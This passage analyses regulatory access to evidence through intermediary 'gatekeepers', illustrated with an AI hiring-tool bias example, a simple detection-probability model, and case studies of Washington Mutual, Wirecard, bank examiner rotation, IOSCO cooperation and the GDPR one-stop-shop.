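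### What a gatekeeper adds

The first argument for a gatekeeper is that it has technical staff, which a small equality body may lack. Suppose the software company's file shows equal pass rates for older and younger applicants. An experienced engineer might notice that the "older" sample CVs all had recent graduation dates, so the test could not have revealed the bias.

A gatekeeper can also compare cases. Suppose forty small employers use the hiring tool, each with 200 younger applicants and 50 older ones. At each, the tool passes 60 of the younger applicants and 9 of the older, the same rates as at the supermarket. With so few applicants, a fair tool would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in ten. One employer's logs would therefore be weak evidence, but a gatekeeper could combine the logs from all forty, which would be as conclusive as the supermarket's.

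*The architecture of supervision (2019)*, a European Central Bank working paper, identifies similar advantages in a large central bank supervisor, which can spread its costs and see risks across the whole sector. But it may be less specialised than local supervisors and more distant from the banks. In a discrimination case, less specialisation could mean more filtering.

Less duplication would free staff to investigate. Fifteen federal agencies play a part in the American food safety system (Freeman and Rossi 2012, *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*). The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the system in 2008 and found "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources". A gatekeeper that has already obtained a technical file for one overseer could give it to the next within a day, perhaps sooner than the company would answer a new demand.

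Finally, a gatekeeper can improve security. Sales accepts that intelligence agencies sometimes have compelling reasons to withhold information, such as protecting a spy's identity. A police force's AI system might raise similar concerns. Better security can also help detection if companies answer more fully when they trust the agency holding their secrets.

Only the security argument depends much on the gatekeeper's power to refuse. An equality body could obtain the logs itself and ask the authority's engineers to help read them, and a contact point with no power to refuse could prevent most duplicate requests. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, treat overlapping authority and coordination as separate choices. Two agencies can each have the power to demand evidence and still have a duty to work together. A related chapter, *Differentiating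 Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11*, argues that Congress confused centralisation with coordination after the attacks, centralising parts of the intelligence community when the agencies had mainly failed to coordinate.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can compare the losses with the gains. It is only illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose an AI tool is causing harm and the overseer has decided to seek the evidence. Under routed access, it detects the harm only if three things happen:

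- its request passes the threshold test, with probability t;
- the gatekeeper forwards the relevant evidence, with probability f;
- the overseer recognises the harm in that evidence with the gatekeeper's help, with probability r1.

Under direct access, the company must comply with the overseer's demand, with probability a, and the overseer must recognise the harm without help, with probability r2. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Routed access therefore detects more harm when:

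t × f × r1 > a × r2

If t is 0.6, f is 0.7 and a is 0.9, the relevant evidence reaches the overseer 42% of the time through the gatekeeper and 90% of the time directly. To make up for this, the gatekeeper's help must make the overseer more than 2.1 times as likely to recognise the harm. That is impossible if the overseer would recognise it unaided more than 47% of the time, because r1, the recognition rate with the gatekeeper's help, cannot exceed 100%.

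The better route can therefore differ between two kinds of evidence in the same case. An equality body might have a 90% chance of recognising bias in a table of pass rates by age. Direct access would then detect the harm 81% of the time, and routed access at most 42%. The same body might have a 10% chance of recognising bias in source code without help, and a 50% chance with an engineer's help. Routed access would then detect the harm 21% of the time, and direct access 9%.

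The last column below gives the value that r1 divided by r2 must exceed for routed access to do better.

| Situation | t | f | a | Help needed (r1 ÷ r2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Two such gatekeepers in a row | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| A gatekeeper that forwards nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| An overseer with weak direct powers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

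An overseer with weak powers, such as an ombudsman, gains from routed access even if the gatekeeper provides no technical help. An equality body may need to go through a second gatekeeper when the provider is abroad, which makes routed access much harder to justify on these numbers.

Freeman and Rossi's classification of shared authority helps explain why. In one of their four types, several agencies must all approve an action, as when a power line across federal land needs several permits, so each added agency could veto it. In another, each agency can act alone, as the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can in competition cases, so adding an agency provides another chance of success.

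An overseer with both direct access and the gatekeeper's technical help would detect the harm with probability a × r1. With the numbers in the first row, this is higher than the probability under routed access, however good the help is. Objections to this arrangement would have to be based on security, the cost to companies or the gatekeeper's limited staff time.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the gatekeeper's help is equally useful in every case. If the threshold test is circular, the requests that pass will tend to come from cases where the overseer already had strong evidence and needed the help least. The average benefit of help would then overstate what access through the gatekeeper achieves.

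The gatekeeper might also find the harm in its own inspections. Suppose it has a 30% chance of finding it, and the overseer has a 36% chance whether it gets evidence directly or through the gatekeeper. If their errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them finds the harm. If the overseer finds everything the gatekeeper would have found, the gatekeeper adds nothing and the chance stays at 36%. Getting evidence through the gatekeeper probably brings the chance closer to 36%, because a gatekeeper that doesn't realize graduation years matter will miss the bias and also leave those years out of the evidence it forwards.

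Two American intelligence failures show why more sharing doesn't always solve this. *Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) uses organisational economics to analyse the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. Before the attacks, agencies held information they had not shared. But sharing can also lead to herding, in which analysts follow one another's conclusions, and this danger is relevant to the Iraq error. Likewise, an equality body may be less likely to look for bias if the file arrives with the gatekeeper's opinion that the tool is fair.

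These examples favour giving a second agency its own access. Scholars of public administration have long disagreed about such redundancy. Martin Landau defended it in 1969, while others regard it as waste. Freeman and Rossi give an example from offshore drilling, in which a Coast Guard inspection could reveal a safety problem after the drilling agency had failed to enforce its rules. They also cite Jason Marisam's argument that agencies with duplicate duties most often leave the work to each other. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* reaches a related result in a formal model, in which separate national supervisors monitor banks too little because they fail to coordinate.

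A second agency may therefore add less than the independent-error calculation suggests. If the gatekeeper became less careful because the equality body had its own access, and its chance of finding the harm fell from 30% to 15%, the combined chance would be 46% rather than 55%. That is still better than 36%, but about half the benefit of having two agencies would be lost.

Companies will also respond to changes in the chance of detection. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor deciding how much to spend on reducing harm. The vendor expects a penalty only if someone obtains verifiable evidence, and the vendor partly controls that evidence. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when customers cannot easily switch vendors and no independent auditor has access. It falls to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when strong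 audit rights are added as well. The numbers are illustrative, and the model has no gatekeeper between two agencies. But its logic implies that an intermediary that lowers the chance of detection would also weaken the vendor's reason to fix a biased tool before selling it.

Companies may also rearrange their business to avoid effective oversight. In Holthausen and Rønde's model, a bank can spread its investments across countries in a way that lets it escape closure. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, found related behaviour in data on 268 cooperation agreements. When agreements covered a banking group's operations in some countries, the group moved lending and risk to subsidiaries in others. This distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average. An AI company could similarly base itself in a country with a slow market surveillance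 authority.

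## What happened when financial supervisors had to go through another supervisor?

Official inquiries have examined two financial collapses in which an overseer relied on another body for evidence, those of the American bank Washington Mutual in 2008 and the German payments company Wirecard in 2020. Both found that this arrangement kept the overseer from information it needed, but neither showed that better access would have exposed the trouble much earlier. In the Wirecard case, some of the most useful warnings got lost inside a single agency. Statistical studies cover far more banks and countries, but they measure detection only indirectly.

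### An insurer that had to ask

Washington Mutual was a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, and its collapse on 25 September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Its primary supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), examined the bank and could order it to correct problems. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its deposits and would have to cover the losses if the bank failed. In 2008 the FDIC estimated that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund.

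A federal statute let the FDIC's board order a special examination of any insured bank whenever the board thought one necessary, the FDIC's inspector general told a Senate subcommittee (Rymer 2010, *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank*). In January 2002, however, the board approved an agreement with the other bank regulators that limited how the FDIC would use this power. The regulators wanted to spare banks duplicate examinations. In practice, the FDIC gave up direct access and accepted backup access controlled by the OTS.

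Under the agreement, the FDIC had to send the OTS a written request and pass a threshold test. It passed if the bank was short of capital or had an official rating, known as CAMELS, of 3 or worse on a scale from 1 (sound in every respect) to 5 (extremely unsafe). Otherwise, the FDIC had to show that the bank's condition was deteriorating materially, or that some other adverse development might soon put it in trouble. The OTS decided whether the FDIC had shown this, and it also set the CAMELS rating.

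The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) called the logic "circular", because the FDIC had to show a high level of risk to get the information it needed to assess risk. Using the rating as the main trigger made this worse. A rating of 3 meant the OTS already had concerns, so the FDIC would struggle to examine banks whose problems the OTS had not recognised.

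Even after passing the test, the FDIC had to rely on the OTS's work as far as possible and did not get direct access to a bank's data.

### Four years of requests

Until 2005 the FDIC and the OTS worked well together. The FDIC was the primary supervisor of a smaller bank with the same parent company as Washington Mutual, and the OTS routinely used FDIC examiners in its own examinations. Then the smaller bank merged into Washington Mutual. The FDIC kept one examiner monitoring Washington Mutual full time, but had to request backup access to send anyone else. It made a request in each of the next four years.

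The OTS granted the 2005 request but would not let the FDIC review subprime lending by Long Beach Mortgage Company, arguing that the lender belonged to Washington Mutual's parent company rather than to the bank.

In 2006 the FDIC asked to join reviews of higher-risk lending and other subjects. The OTS refused on 1 September. Its letter pointed out that the FDIC had not disagreed with any of its findings, and promised to share the results of its own work. Internal emails show that OTS officials thought even the "deteriorating condition" test required a rating of 3. According to Rymer, the agreement contained no such requirement. The OTS's reading left the FDIC no way to get access to a bank that the OTS rated as sound.

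The FDIC replied that it didn't need to disagree with the OTS before making a request. That seems right, since an overseer can hardly dispute conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. The argument went up to officials in Washington, and on 10 November, ten weeks after the refusal, the OTS reversed its decision. The FDIC's full-time examiner could now work at the bank while the OTS team was there, but had to send every request for information through the OTS's examiner-in-charge. The OTS would consider additional FDIC staff case by case.

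In 2007 the OTS granted access again but withheld the files on individual home loans. The FDIC wanted them because it was worried about the bank's lending standards and suspected that OTS examiners had not read enough files to understand the risk. It also wanted to check whether the bank was following new federal guidance on unconventional mortgages. In emails, the OTS classed reading loan files as examination, which was its own job, rather than assessment of insurance risk. So the FDIC could learn what the OTS thought of the loans but could not check that view against the records. In 2008 the OTS complained that nine FDIC examiners were too many, and withheld the files again.

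Rymer testified that the OTS treated the FDIC's requests as an insult to the competence of OTS examiners. The agencies also had different interests by 2008, as William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, observed at the time. The OTS wanted to restore the bank to health, while an insurer wants to deal with a failing bank early, before it loses more value.

### The FDIC's rating and the bank's premium

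Every quarter the FDIC gave Washington Mutual a confidential risk rating, from A for low concern to E for serious concern. This rating worsened four times between 2004 and 2008. But the FDIC's own regulations required it to set the bank's insurance category from the official rating and the bank's capital, so the confidential rating had no effect on the category.

| Assessment period | FDIC's own rating | Official rating | Insurance category | Premium charged |
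| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2003 to January 2004 | B | 2 | Lowest risk | None |
| July 2004 to July 2006 | B/C | 2 | Lowest risk | None |
| March 2007 | B/C | 2 | Lowest risk | $33 million |
| June to December 2007 | C | 2 | Lowest risk | $91 million |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | Second lowest | $39 million |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | Second lowest | $52 million |

Until 2007, the FDIC could not charge insurance premiums to any bank in the lowest-risk category, because its funds had exceeded a legal limit. Washington Mutual's first premiums that year were therefore unrelated to its condition. A one-off credit from Congress covered about three quarters of its charges, so it paid only $51 million in all.

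In May 2008 the FDIC first signalled that it disagreed with the official rating. It wanted the bank rated 4 and thought it needed another $5 billion in capital. Staff at the regional offices of the FDIC and the OTS argued through August. On 8 September the FDIC's head of supervision took the matter to the OTS's chief operating officer, who replied that the regional offices should first finish the procedure for disagreements. The OTS lowered the rating to 4 on 18 September, seven days before the bank failed.

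By then the change could not affect the premium. At the rates in force, a well-capitalised bank rated 4 paid 28 cents a year for every $100 of deposits, compared with 10 cents for a bank rated 3. If the OTS had given Washington Mutual a 4 before the June 2008 assessment, the charge for that quarter would have been about $145 million instead of $52 million.

### Whether fuller access would have helped

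Until 2008 the FDIC thought the bank's official rating was appropriate and did not challenge it. What it learned from its backup examinations did not change that view before mid-2008. The record therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion that the OTS kept the FDIC from discovering that the bank was in danger. Borrowers were still repaying their loans, so the risks had not yet appeared as losses in the bank's accounts. FDIC examiners later said that nobody could have predicted how sharply house prices would fall or that the market for reselling mortgages would shut down completely.

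The OTS had all the access it wanted and did no better. Its examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's lending standards, yet the OTS kept the rating at 2 until February 2008 and never took formal enforcement action. The OTS failed to act on the evidence it had, and another agency with the same files might have done the same.

The FDIC also left some of its own powers unused. It could have made a small adjustment to the premium for the third quarter of 2007, but concluded that downgrades by credit-rating agencies were about to raise the premium anyway. In 2008 it considered taking enforcement action itself, but it would normally have had to make a formal recommendation to the OTS, wait 60 days and then petition the FDIC board, whose members included the director of the OTS. Officials decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS to change the rating.

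The insurance fund lost nothing, because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank. That is weak evidence that the oversight worked, since the FDIC's own estimate shows how much depended on finding a buyer. IndyMac, another OTS-supervised bank, also failed in 2008, and its failure consumed 24% of the fund. The OTS had rated IndyMac 2 until shortly before it failed, and FDIC examiners had generally agreed with that rating.

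The main uncertainty is what the loan files would have shown. The FDIC accepted the rating because it saw no losses yet, and the files might have shown that losses were coming. But the FDIC already knew in 2005 that the bank's lending standards were deficient, so the files would probably have changed its mind only if they were much worse than it expected. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General concluded that the agreement did not give the FDIC the access it needed, but they did not claim that access would have saved the bank. They blamed the failure mainly on the bank's lending strategy, and thought it speculative to say that tougher action by the OTS would have prevented it.

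### Two tiers in Germany

At Wirecard, the overseer had stronger powers than the body it relied on. On 22 June 2020 the company, then in Germany's main share index, announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, to find out how German authorities had checked Wirecard's financial statements. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) covers the period from 2015.

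Germany checked listed companies' accounts in two stages. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined them first. Companies took part voluntarily, and the panel could question only the people a company named. It could not ask third parties whether a contract was genuine. The state regulator, BaFin, could compel companies and their auditors to hand over documents, and could inspect premises. But it normally stepped in only if something went wrong in the first stage, for example if the company rejected the panel's findings. It could step in sooner if it had "substantial doubts" about the panel's results or about whether the panel was conducting the examination properly.

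In early 2019 the Financial Times reported allegations of forged and backdated contracts in Wirecard's Asian business. That February BaFin asked the panel to examine the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. BaFin could not set the panel a deadline or tell it how many people to assign, and essentially one examiner did the work. From October 2019 the panel waited for the results of a special investigation that Wirecard commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG. BaFin took over the examination on 24 July 2020, a month after Wirecard filed for insolvency.

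### Doubts that BaFin could not form

BaFin told ESMA that it could not have taken over earlier because it had no substantial doubts. It believed the law reserved this step for exceptional cases, such as obvious and gross errors. The panel appeared to be working, and examinations that found errors took about 13 months on average. Waiting for KPMG also seemed sensible, since KPMG had far more resources than the panel.

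ESMA questioned whether BaFin knew enough to judge. BaFin heard about the examination mainly in short updates at quarterly meetings. The panel considered most details of its work confidential and doubted that it had to report to BaFin before an examination ended. BaFin disagreed, but it had never before requested an interim report in any case, and it did not request one in this case until KPMG had published its findings in late April 2020. The German parliament's research service sided with BaFin on the legal question on 2 July 2020, which was too late to help.

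The test for taking over was circular in much the same way as the one at Washington Mutual. BaFin had to know what the panel had checked and missed before it could take over, and the best way to find out was to take over. It had used the power several times before, but always after the panel had finished.

Once an examination was over, BaFin could not see the file if the company had accepted the result. The panel examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts between April 2015 and December 2016 and found no material error. ESMA later concluded that the panel should have been more sceptical and done more to check allegations from whistleblowers and the press. BaFin could not have reached the same conclusion from the file, because it had no access to it.

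The two bodies also disagreed about who should deal with fraud. The panel believed it could do little if a company's top managers were lying, because it depended on them for documents. It argued that BaFin could have taken over if it suspected fraud, while BaFin believed the panel remained responsible. They had discussed this at a meeting in October 2015 but left with different understandings of what they had agreed. When responsibility is unclear in this way, an overseer and a gatekeeper can each leave a case to the other, even if neither has refused to act.

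### What secrecy rules held back

Confidentiality rules restricted sharing in both directions. BaFin could not give the panel information from its bank supervision or market-abuse investigations, because the panel was a private organisation. BaFin could pass on a whistleblower's material only if the whistleblower consented, so it often could not use anonymous tips.

In early 2019, for example, an anonymous whistleblower sent BaFin a preliminary report by the law firm Rajah & Tann. BaFin did not give it to the panel, which received it in the middle of that year from Wirecard, the company the panel was examining. Another complaint reached BaFin on 8 June 2020. BaFin's market-abuse team forwarded it to the accounting team three weeks later, the whistleblower then consented, and the panel received it on 10 July, after it had finished its work.

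The auditors' regulator had similar limits. The panel had referred 43 cases to it since the start of 2017, but the regulator could tell the panel or BaFin that an auditor had broken the audit rules only if there was a concrete sign of a misstatement in the accounts. Poor auditing makes false accounts more likely, so knowing about these breaches would have helped the panel choose which companies to examine.

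The panel also misread one of BaFin's public decisions because BaFin did not explain its reasons to it. In February 2019 BaFin temporarily banned investors from increasing their bets that Wirecard's share price would fall. The panel inferred that BaFin might have grounds to think the allegations were false, which BaFin later called a misunderstanding. If the panel gave Wirecard more benefit of the doubt as a result, withholding the reasons did more harm than just leaving the panel uninformed.

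### Warnings that stayed in the wrong team

BaFin supervised banks, insurers and securities markets, and its internal rules let staff see any files they needed for their work. Even so, information did not reach the team responsible for company accounts.

On 29 March 2019 the Financial Times questioned revenue that Wirecard attributed to outside payment firms, and Wirecard's share price fell by 9%. Five days later a whistleblower sent BaFin a complaint with a link to the article. BaFin's whistleblower unit forwarded the complaint to the teams for banking supervision, money laundering and the disclosure of inside information. Nobody sent it to the accounting team, which learned of the article in October. On 30 October, nearly seven months after the complaint, the accounting team asked the panel to extend its examination to the payment firms.

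ESMA found that staff had considered the complaint relevant only to other teams. The engineer in the hiring example makes a similar mistake by leaving out graduation years because they look like education data. The complaint was about more than one kind of wrongdoing, and whoever sorted it had to recognise all of them. Putting several overseers in one building would not solve this problem.

The accounting team also missed public warnings. BaFin's press office circulated newspaper cuttings twice a day, but BaFin could not tell ESMA whether the cuttings had included the important articles. In 2015 the Financial Times's Alphaville blog published two critical pieces about Wirecard, and the share price fell after each. The accounting team reportedly learned of the blog's articles only in 2017. Between 2016 and 2018 BaFin could have asked the panel to examine Wirecard's latest accounts, but did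 not.

ESMA did not claim that wider powers would have exposed the fraud before June 2020. It accepted that a complex international fraud involving top managers is very hard to uncover and gave credit to persistent journalists. KPMG's investigation reportedly took six months, €10 million and up to 40 staff, and its report contained warning signs but, in BaFin's account, no finding of fraud. The panel's whole budget for special examinations in 2018 was €400,000. ESMA's reviewers said they had tried to disregard what became known later. Hindsight could still distort a judgment that BaFin should have suspected fraud, but it matters less for the finding that BaFin lacked the information to judge the panel's work, because that was true whatever Wirecard had done.

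### The reforms

After Washington Mutual failed, the inspectors general recommended that the FDIC renegotiate the 2002 agreement. Rymer argued that the FDIC should not have to prove a particular level of risk at a very large bank, because the bank's size alone makes its failure dangerous to the fund. He wanted the FDIC to have sufficient and timely access at every insured bank with at least $10 billion in assets. An overseer can check a bank's size without seeing its files, so it doesn't need access to show that it qualifies for access.

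The FDIC accepted the recommendation, and a revised agreement followed in July 2010. The FDIC also planned a new way to price insurance for large banks that would depend less on other supervisors' ratings. The agreement's effect is hard to judge because Congress passed a law that same month abolishing the OTS, which had resisted giving the FDIC access. Any later improvement in access might owe more to the abolition of the OTS than to the agreement.

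Germany went further and ended the two-stage system. BaFin alone now checks listed companies' accounts, with wider investigative powers and fewer limits on sharing information. In its follow-up review, ESMA (2024) found that Germany had substantially strengthened supervision and that BaFin fully complied with European guidelines on enforcing accounting rules. ESMA still wanted BaFin to be more independent of the government and BaFin's staff to disclose more about their share dealing, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*.

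ESMA's follow-up measured progress on its own recommendations, which is useful but doesn't show whether BaFin now catches more false accounts or catches them sooner. Large accounting frauds are rare, so several years without one would reveal little about whether supervision had improved. After the reform, BaFin no longer has to ask another body for evidence, but its own teams still need to talk to each other.

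### How much the examiner matters

One study uses an unusual feature of American law to compare supervisors systematically. Since the 1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. The calendar decides whose turn it is, so state examiners shouldn't systematically find the same bank in better health than federal ones do. If their ratings differ consistently, the likely reason is the examiners. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare ratings of the same banks. An earlier version covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

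Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap widened when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment was the most important explanation for it. This suggests that state supervisors were reluctant to be hard on banks when jobs were scarce. A shortage of money and skilled staff also contributed. The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks later.

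States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and failed banks there were more costly to resolve. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the rotation shows only that examiners differ, and states with lenient supervisors may differ from others in ways that also affect failures. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues wrote in their 2013 abstract that inconsistency "adversely impacts" how well regulation works, but in the published version (2014) they wrote that it "may" do so.

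Both sets of examiners could see the bank's records, so the study does not test what happens when one agency withholds evidence from another. But it is relevant to threshold tests like the one in the 2002 agreement, under which a rating of 3 gave the FDIC a clear basis for a request. If two examiners can differ so much about the same bank, whether the bank meets such a threshold depends partly on who rated it. The threshold will also be hardest to meet when a gatekeeper has reasons to be lenient, which for state supervisors was during a local downturn, when banks are more likely to fail.

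The researchers also found that supervision became significantly more lenient once state and federal supervisors began taking turns. Before then, both had overseen the same bank in every period. This is some evidence for keeping a second agency that does its own examination every time, although a comparison before and after a new law can also pick up other changes from those years.

### Evidence from abroad

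Securities regulators have a harder problem than the FDIC had, because they have no legal right to gather evidence in another country and must ask the local regulator for help. Since 2002, many have joined a legally non-binding agreement to share information, drawn up by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). By January 2020 the agreement had 116 members, so regulators in more than 6,000 pairs of countries had agreed to help each other.

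Countries joined the agreement at different times, so researchers can compare pairs that had just become linked with pairs that had not. *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (Silvers 2020) found that the agreement increased cross-border enforcement. An earlier paper, *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes* (Silvers 2018), found that it improved the US Securities and Exchange Commission's ability to pursue cases abroad. More enforcement does not necessarily mean more detection, since a regulator may already have known about a case and lacked only the evidence to pursue it. Still, enforcement is closer to what an overseer wants than bank stability, which the research on banking agreements measured.

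Two other studies measured foreign investment. Silvers (2021), in a paper attached to a letter to the Financial Stability Board (*Outsourcing and third-party relationships*), used yearly data on share ownership between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2017, controlling for lasting features of each pair and for changes in each country's economy that affected all its partners. Once two countries were linked, investment between them rose by 11% relative to comparable pairs, equivalent to about $1.8 trillion across all countries. *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) studied mutual funds and found a relative increase of $110 billion in foreign investment in companies that also had a US listing.

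Investment is only an indirect measure of whether regulators find wrongdoing. About 78% of the 11% increase in investment came in the year the two countries became linked, when joint investigations had little time to produce results, so investors may have been responding mostly to the expectation of better enforcement. Silvers acknowledges that the study's design can't rule out omitted factors or reverse causation, though both are less likely because countries became linked at different times.

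These studies compare getting help from a gatekeeper with getting very little evidence, so they support routed access for an overseer with no practical alternative, such as an equality body that needs a file from a company abroad. They aren't evidence on whether an overseer should give up direct access it already has, as the FDIC did in 2002. Gatekeepers must also qualify to join the IOSCO agreement. A country whose laws forbid sharing information with foreign authorities, or whose regulator lacks the necessary competence, may have to fix that before joining.

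## What has reliance on a lead authority done to data protection enforcement?

When a company uses personal data in several European countries, the GDPR puts one national data protection authority in charge of the case, and the others depend on it for most of their evidence. These other authorities have more protection than the FDIC or BaFin had, because they can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and a board of all the authorities can overrule it. Some large cases have still taken years, and in complaints about Meta the lead authority left out a question about sensitive data that the board wanted investigated. Official figures don't measure how many violations the system misses.

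### How the one-stop-shop works

This arrangement, called the one-stop-shop, applies to a company with offices in several member states, or with one office whose use of data substantially affects people in several. The authority in the country of the company's main or only European office becomes the lead authority and the company's "sole interlocutor" for that use of data. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026), so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads many of the largest cases.

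Suppose the software company in the hiring case has its European head office in Dublin, while the supermarket operates only in Spain. The Spanish authority can question the supermarket directly, but it would normally have to rely on the Irish authority to investigate the software company's use of applicants' data across Europe. If the software company had no European office, it would have no lead authority, and every country's authority could investigate it.

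The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) breaks a cross-border case into these steps:

1. The lead authority investigates and shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned, such as those that received complaints.
2. It sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to raise "relevant and reasoned" objections.
3. If it accepts an objection, it revises the draft. If it doesn't, it refers the dispute to the EDPB, on which all the authorities sit.
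4. The EDPB makes a binding decision on the dispute, and the lead authority bases its final decision on that.

The GDPR requires the lead authority to share relevant information "without delay", but it doesn't list what is relevant or set a deadline in days. Another authority may therefore see little of the evidence until the lead authority sends its draft decision.

The lead authority enforces the same law as the authorities that depend on it, so it is less likely than a product-safety engineer to leave out a document because it doesn't see why the document matters to them. It also has less special expertise to offer. The bigger danger is that it never investigates an issue, because the other authorities can't read documents it never requested.

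Other authorities have several ways to press for more. The last column below combines the EDPB's figures for 2025 with the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?* summarises parts of the Commission's report.

| GDPR article | What another authority can get | Time limit | Recorded use |
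| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60, cooperation | Relevant information and a draft decision | None in days for information; four weeks to object | 1,299 procedures and 572 final decisions in 2025 |
| 61, mutual assistance | Answers, or an inspection or investigation on its behalf | One month | 376 formal and 4,200 voluntary requests in 2025 |
| 62, joint operations | A place for its own staff in an investigation | One month to respond | Little used |
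| 65, dispute resolution | A binding EDPB decision | One month, with extensions | Nine decisions by the 2024 report; none in 2025 |
| 66, urgent measures | Power to act in its own country for up to three months | Two weeks for an EDPB decision | Five authorities by the 2024 report |

A fundamental rights body under the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 65. If a market surveillance authority decides not to pursue a question, the body can't ask a board of its peers to order an investigation.

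### What the figures show

Data protection authorities registered 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The increase might reflect more violations, more complaints or more active regulators. The 572 final decisions include some on cases from earlier years, so dividing 572 by 414 doesn't give a completion rate.

About 92% of requests for assistance were voluntary. The European Commission reports that authorities favour these informal requests, which carry no deadline or strict duty to answer. That may be a sign of trust, because regulators who expected a refusal would presumably want an enforceable duty to answer. The EDPB's figures don't show how many requests received a useful answer. Ireland received 1,015 requests, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. If Ireland and the EDPB count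 requests in the same way, that is more than a fifth of the total.

The EDPB's cross-border figures for 2025 also leave out how long cases took. Figures from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) are a partial substitute. By its 2024 annual report, the DPC had concluded 82% of the cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority since 2018 (*Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report*, 2025). The DPC reports that it concluded another 208 in 2025, 43% more than the year before. These figures show a shrinking backlog, but they count a complaint the same whether it took five weeks or five years.

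A concluded complaint may also reveal little about a wider problem. Ireland reported 163 amicable resolutions through the cross-border procedure in 2025. If a rejected applicant complains that the software company won't hand over her data, and the company then does so, she has what she asked for, but nobody has compared the pass rates of the other 10,000 applicants.

The urgent route has rarely led to lasting measures. By the time of the Commission's report, authorities in Germany, Finland, Italy, Norway and Spain had used it to impose provisional measures. Two authorities had asked the EDPB to order final measures urgently, and one had succeeded.

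In 2021, Hamburg's authority made the unsuccessful request, which concerned Facebook's use of WhatsApp users' data. The EDPB found no urgency and lacked the information to establish what Facebook was doing with the data, so it asked Ireland to investigate. Much like the FDIC at Washington Mutual, Hamburg needed evidence to bypass the lead authority, but the lead authority was the one in a position to collect it.

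The EDPB issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, and regards this as progress towards consensus. It could be right, since authorities that talk early have fewer disputes later. But it could also be that authorities had given up objecting, or had seen too little evidence to know what to object to.

### Slow investigations and missing evidence

Delay and missing evidence need different remedies, though critics of the one-stop-shop often treat the first as proof of the second. A deadline would help if a slow lead authority has a complete file that the other authorities can read, but if it never asked the company an important question, a deadline would only produce an incomplete decision sooner.

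Several authorities objected to Ireland's draft of its 2021 decision on WhatsApp's privacy notices, and the EDPB required a significantly higher fine than Ireland had proposed. The final fines came to €225 million. The other authorities could disagree with Ireland about the law and the penalty because they could already see what it had found.

Evidence was missing in complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that people in Belgium, Germany and Austria filed in 2018, when the GDPR had just begun to apply. The EDPB concluded in 2022 that Ireland should also have investigated whether the services used special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. It ordered Ireland to conduct new investigations and issue new draft decisions, as the National Law Review's *CJEU Upholds EDPB’s Authority to Order Broader Investigations in Cross-Border Cases*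 explains.

Ireland's DPC sued to annul those orders. It argued that the EDPB "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts", according to IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*. The argument has some merit, because a regulator with limited staff has to choose its cases, and an order from other regulators could displace work it considers more urgent.

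The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge on 29 January 2025. Its judgment in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), which covers Case T-70/23 and two others, confirms that the EDPB can require a lead authority to widen its investigation. The ruling appears to be final, since the EDPB lists all three cases as closed and records no appeal, although it does record appeals against other rulings.

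The other authorities therefore have a remedy when the lead authority leaves a gap, but it comes late. More than six years after the complaints, the regulators were still arguing over whether one of them had to collect the evidence. By then it may be hard to reconstruct what the services had inferred about their users in 2018.

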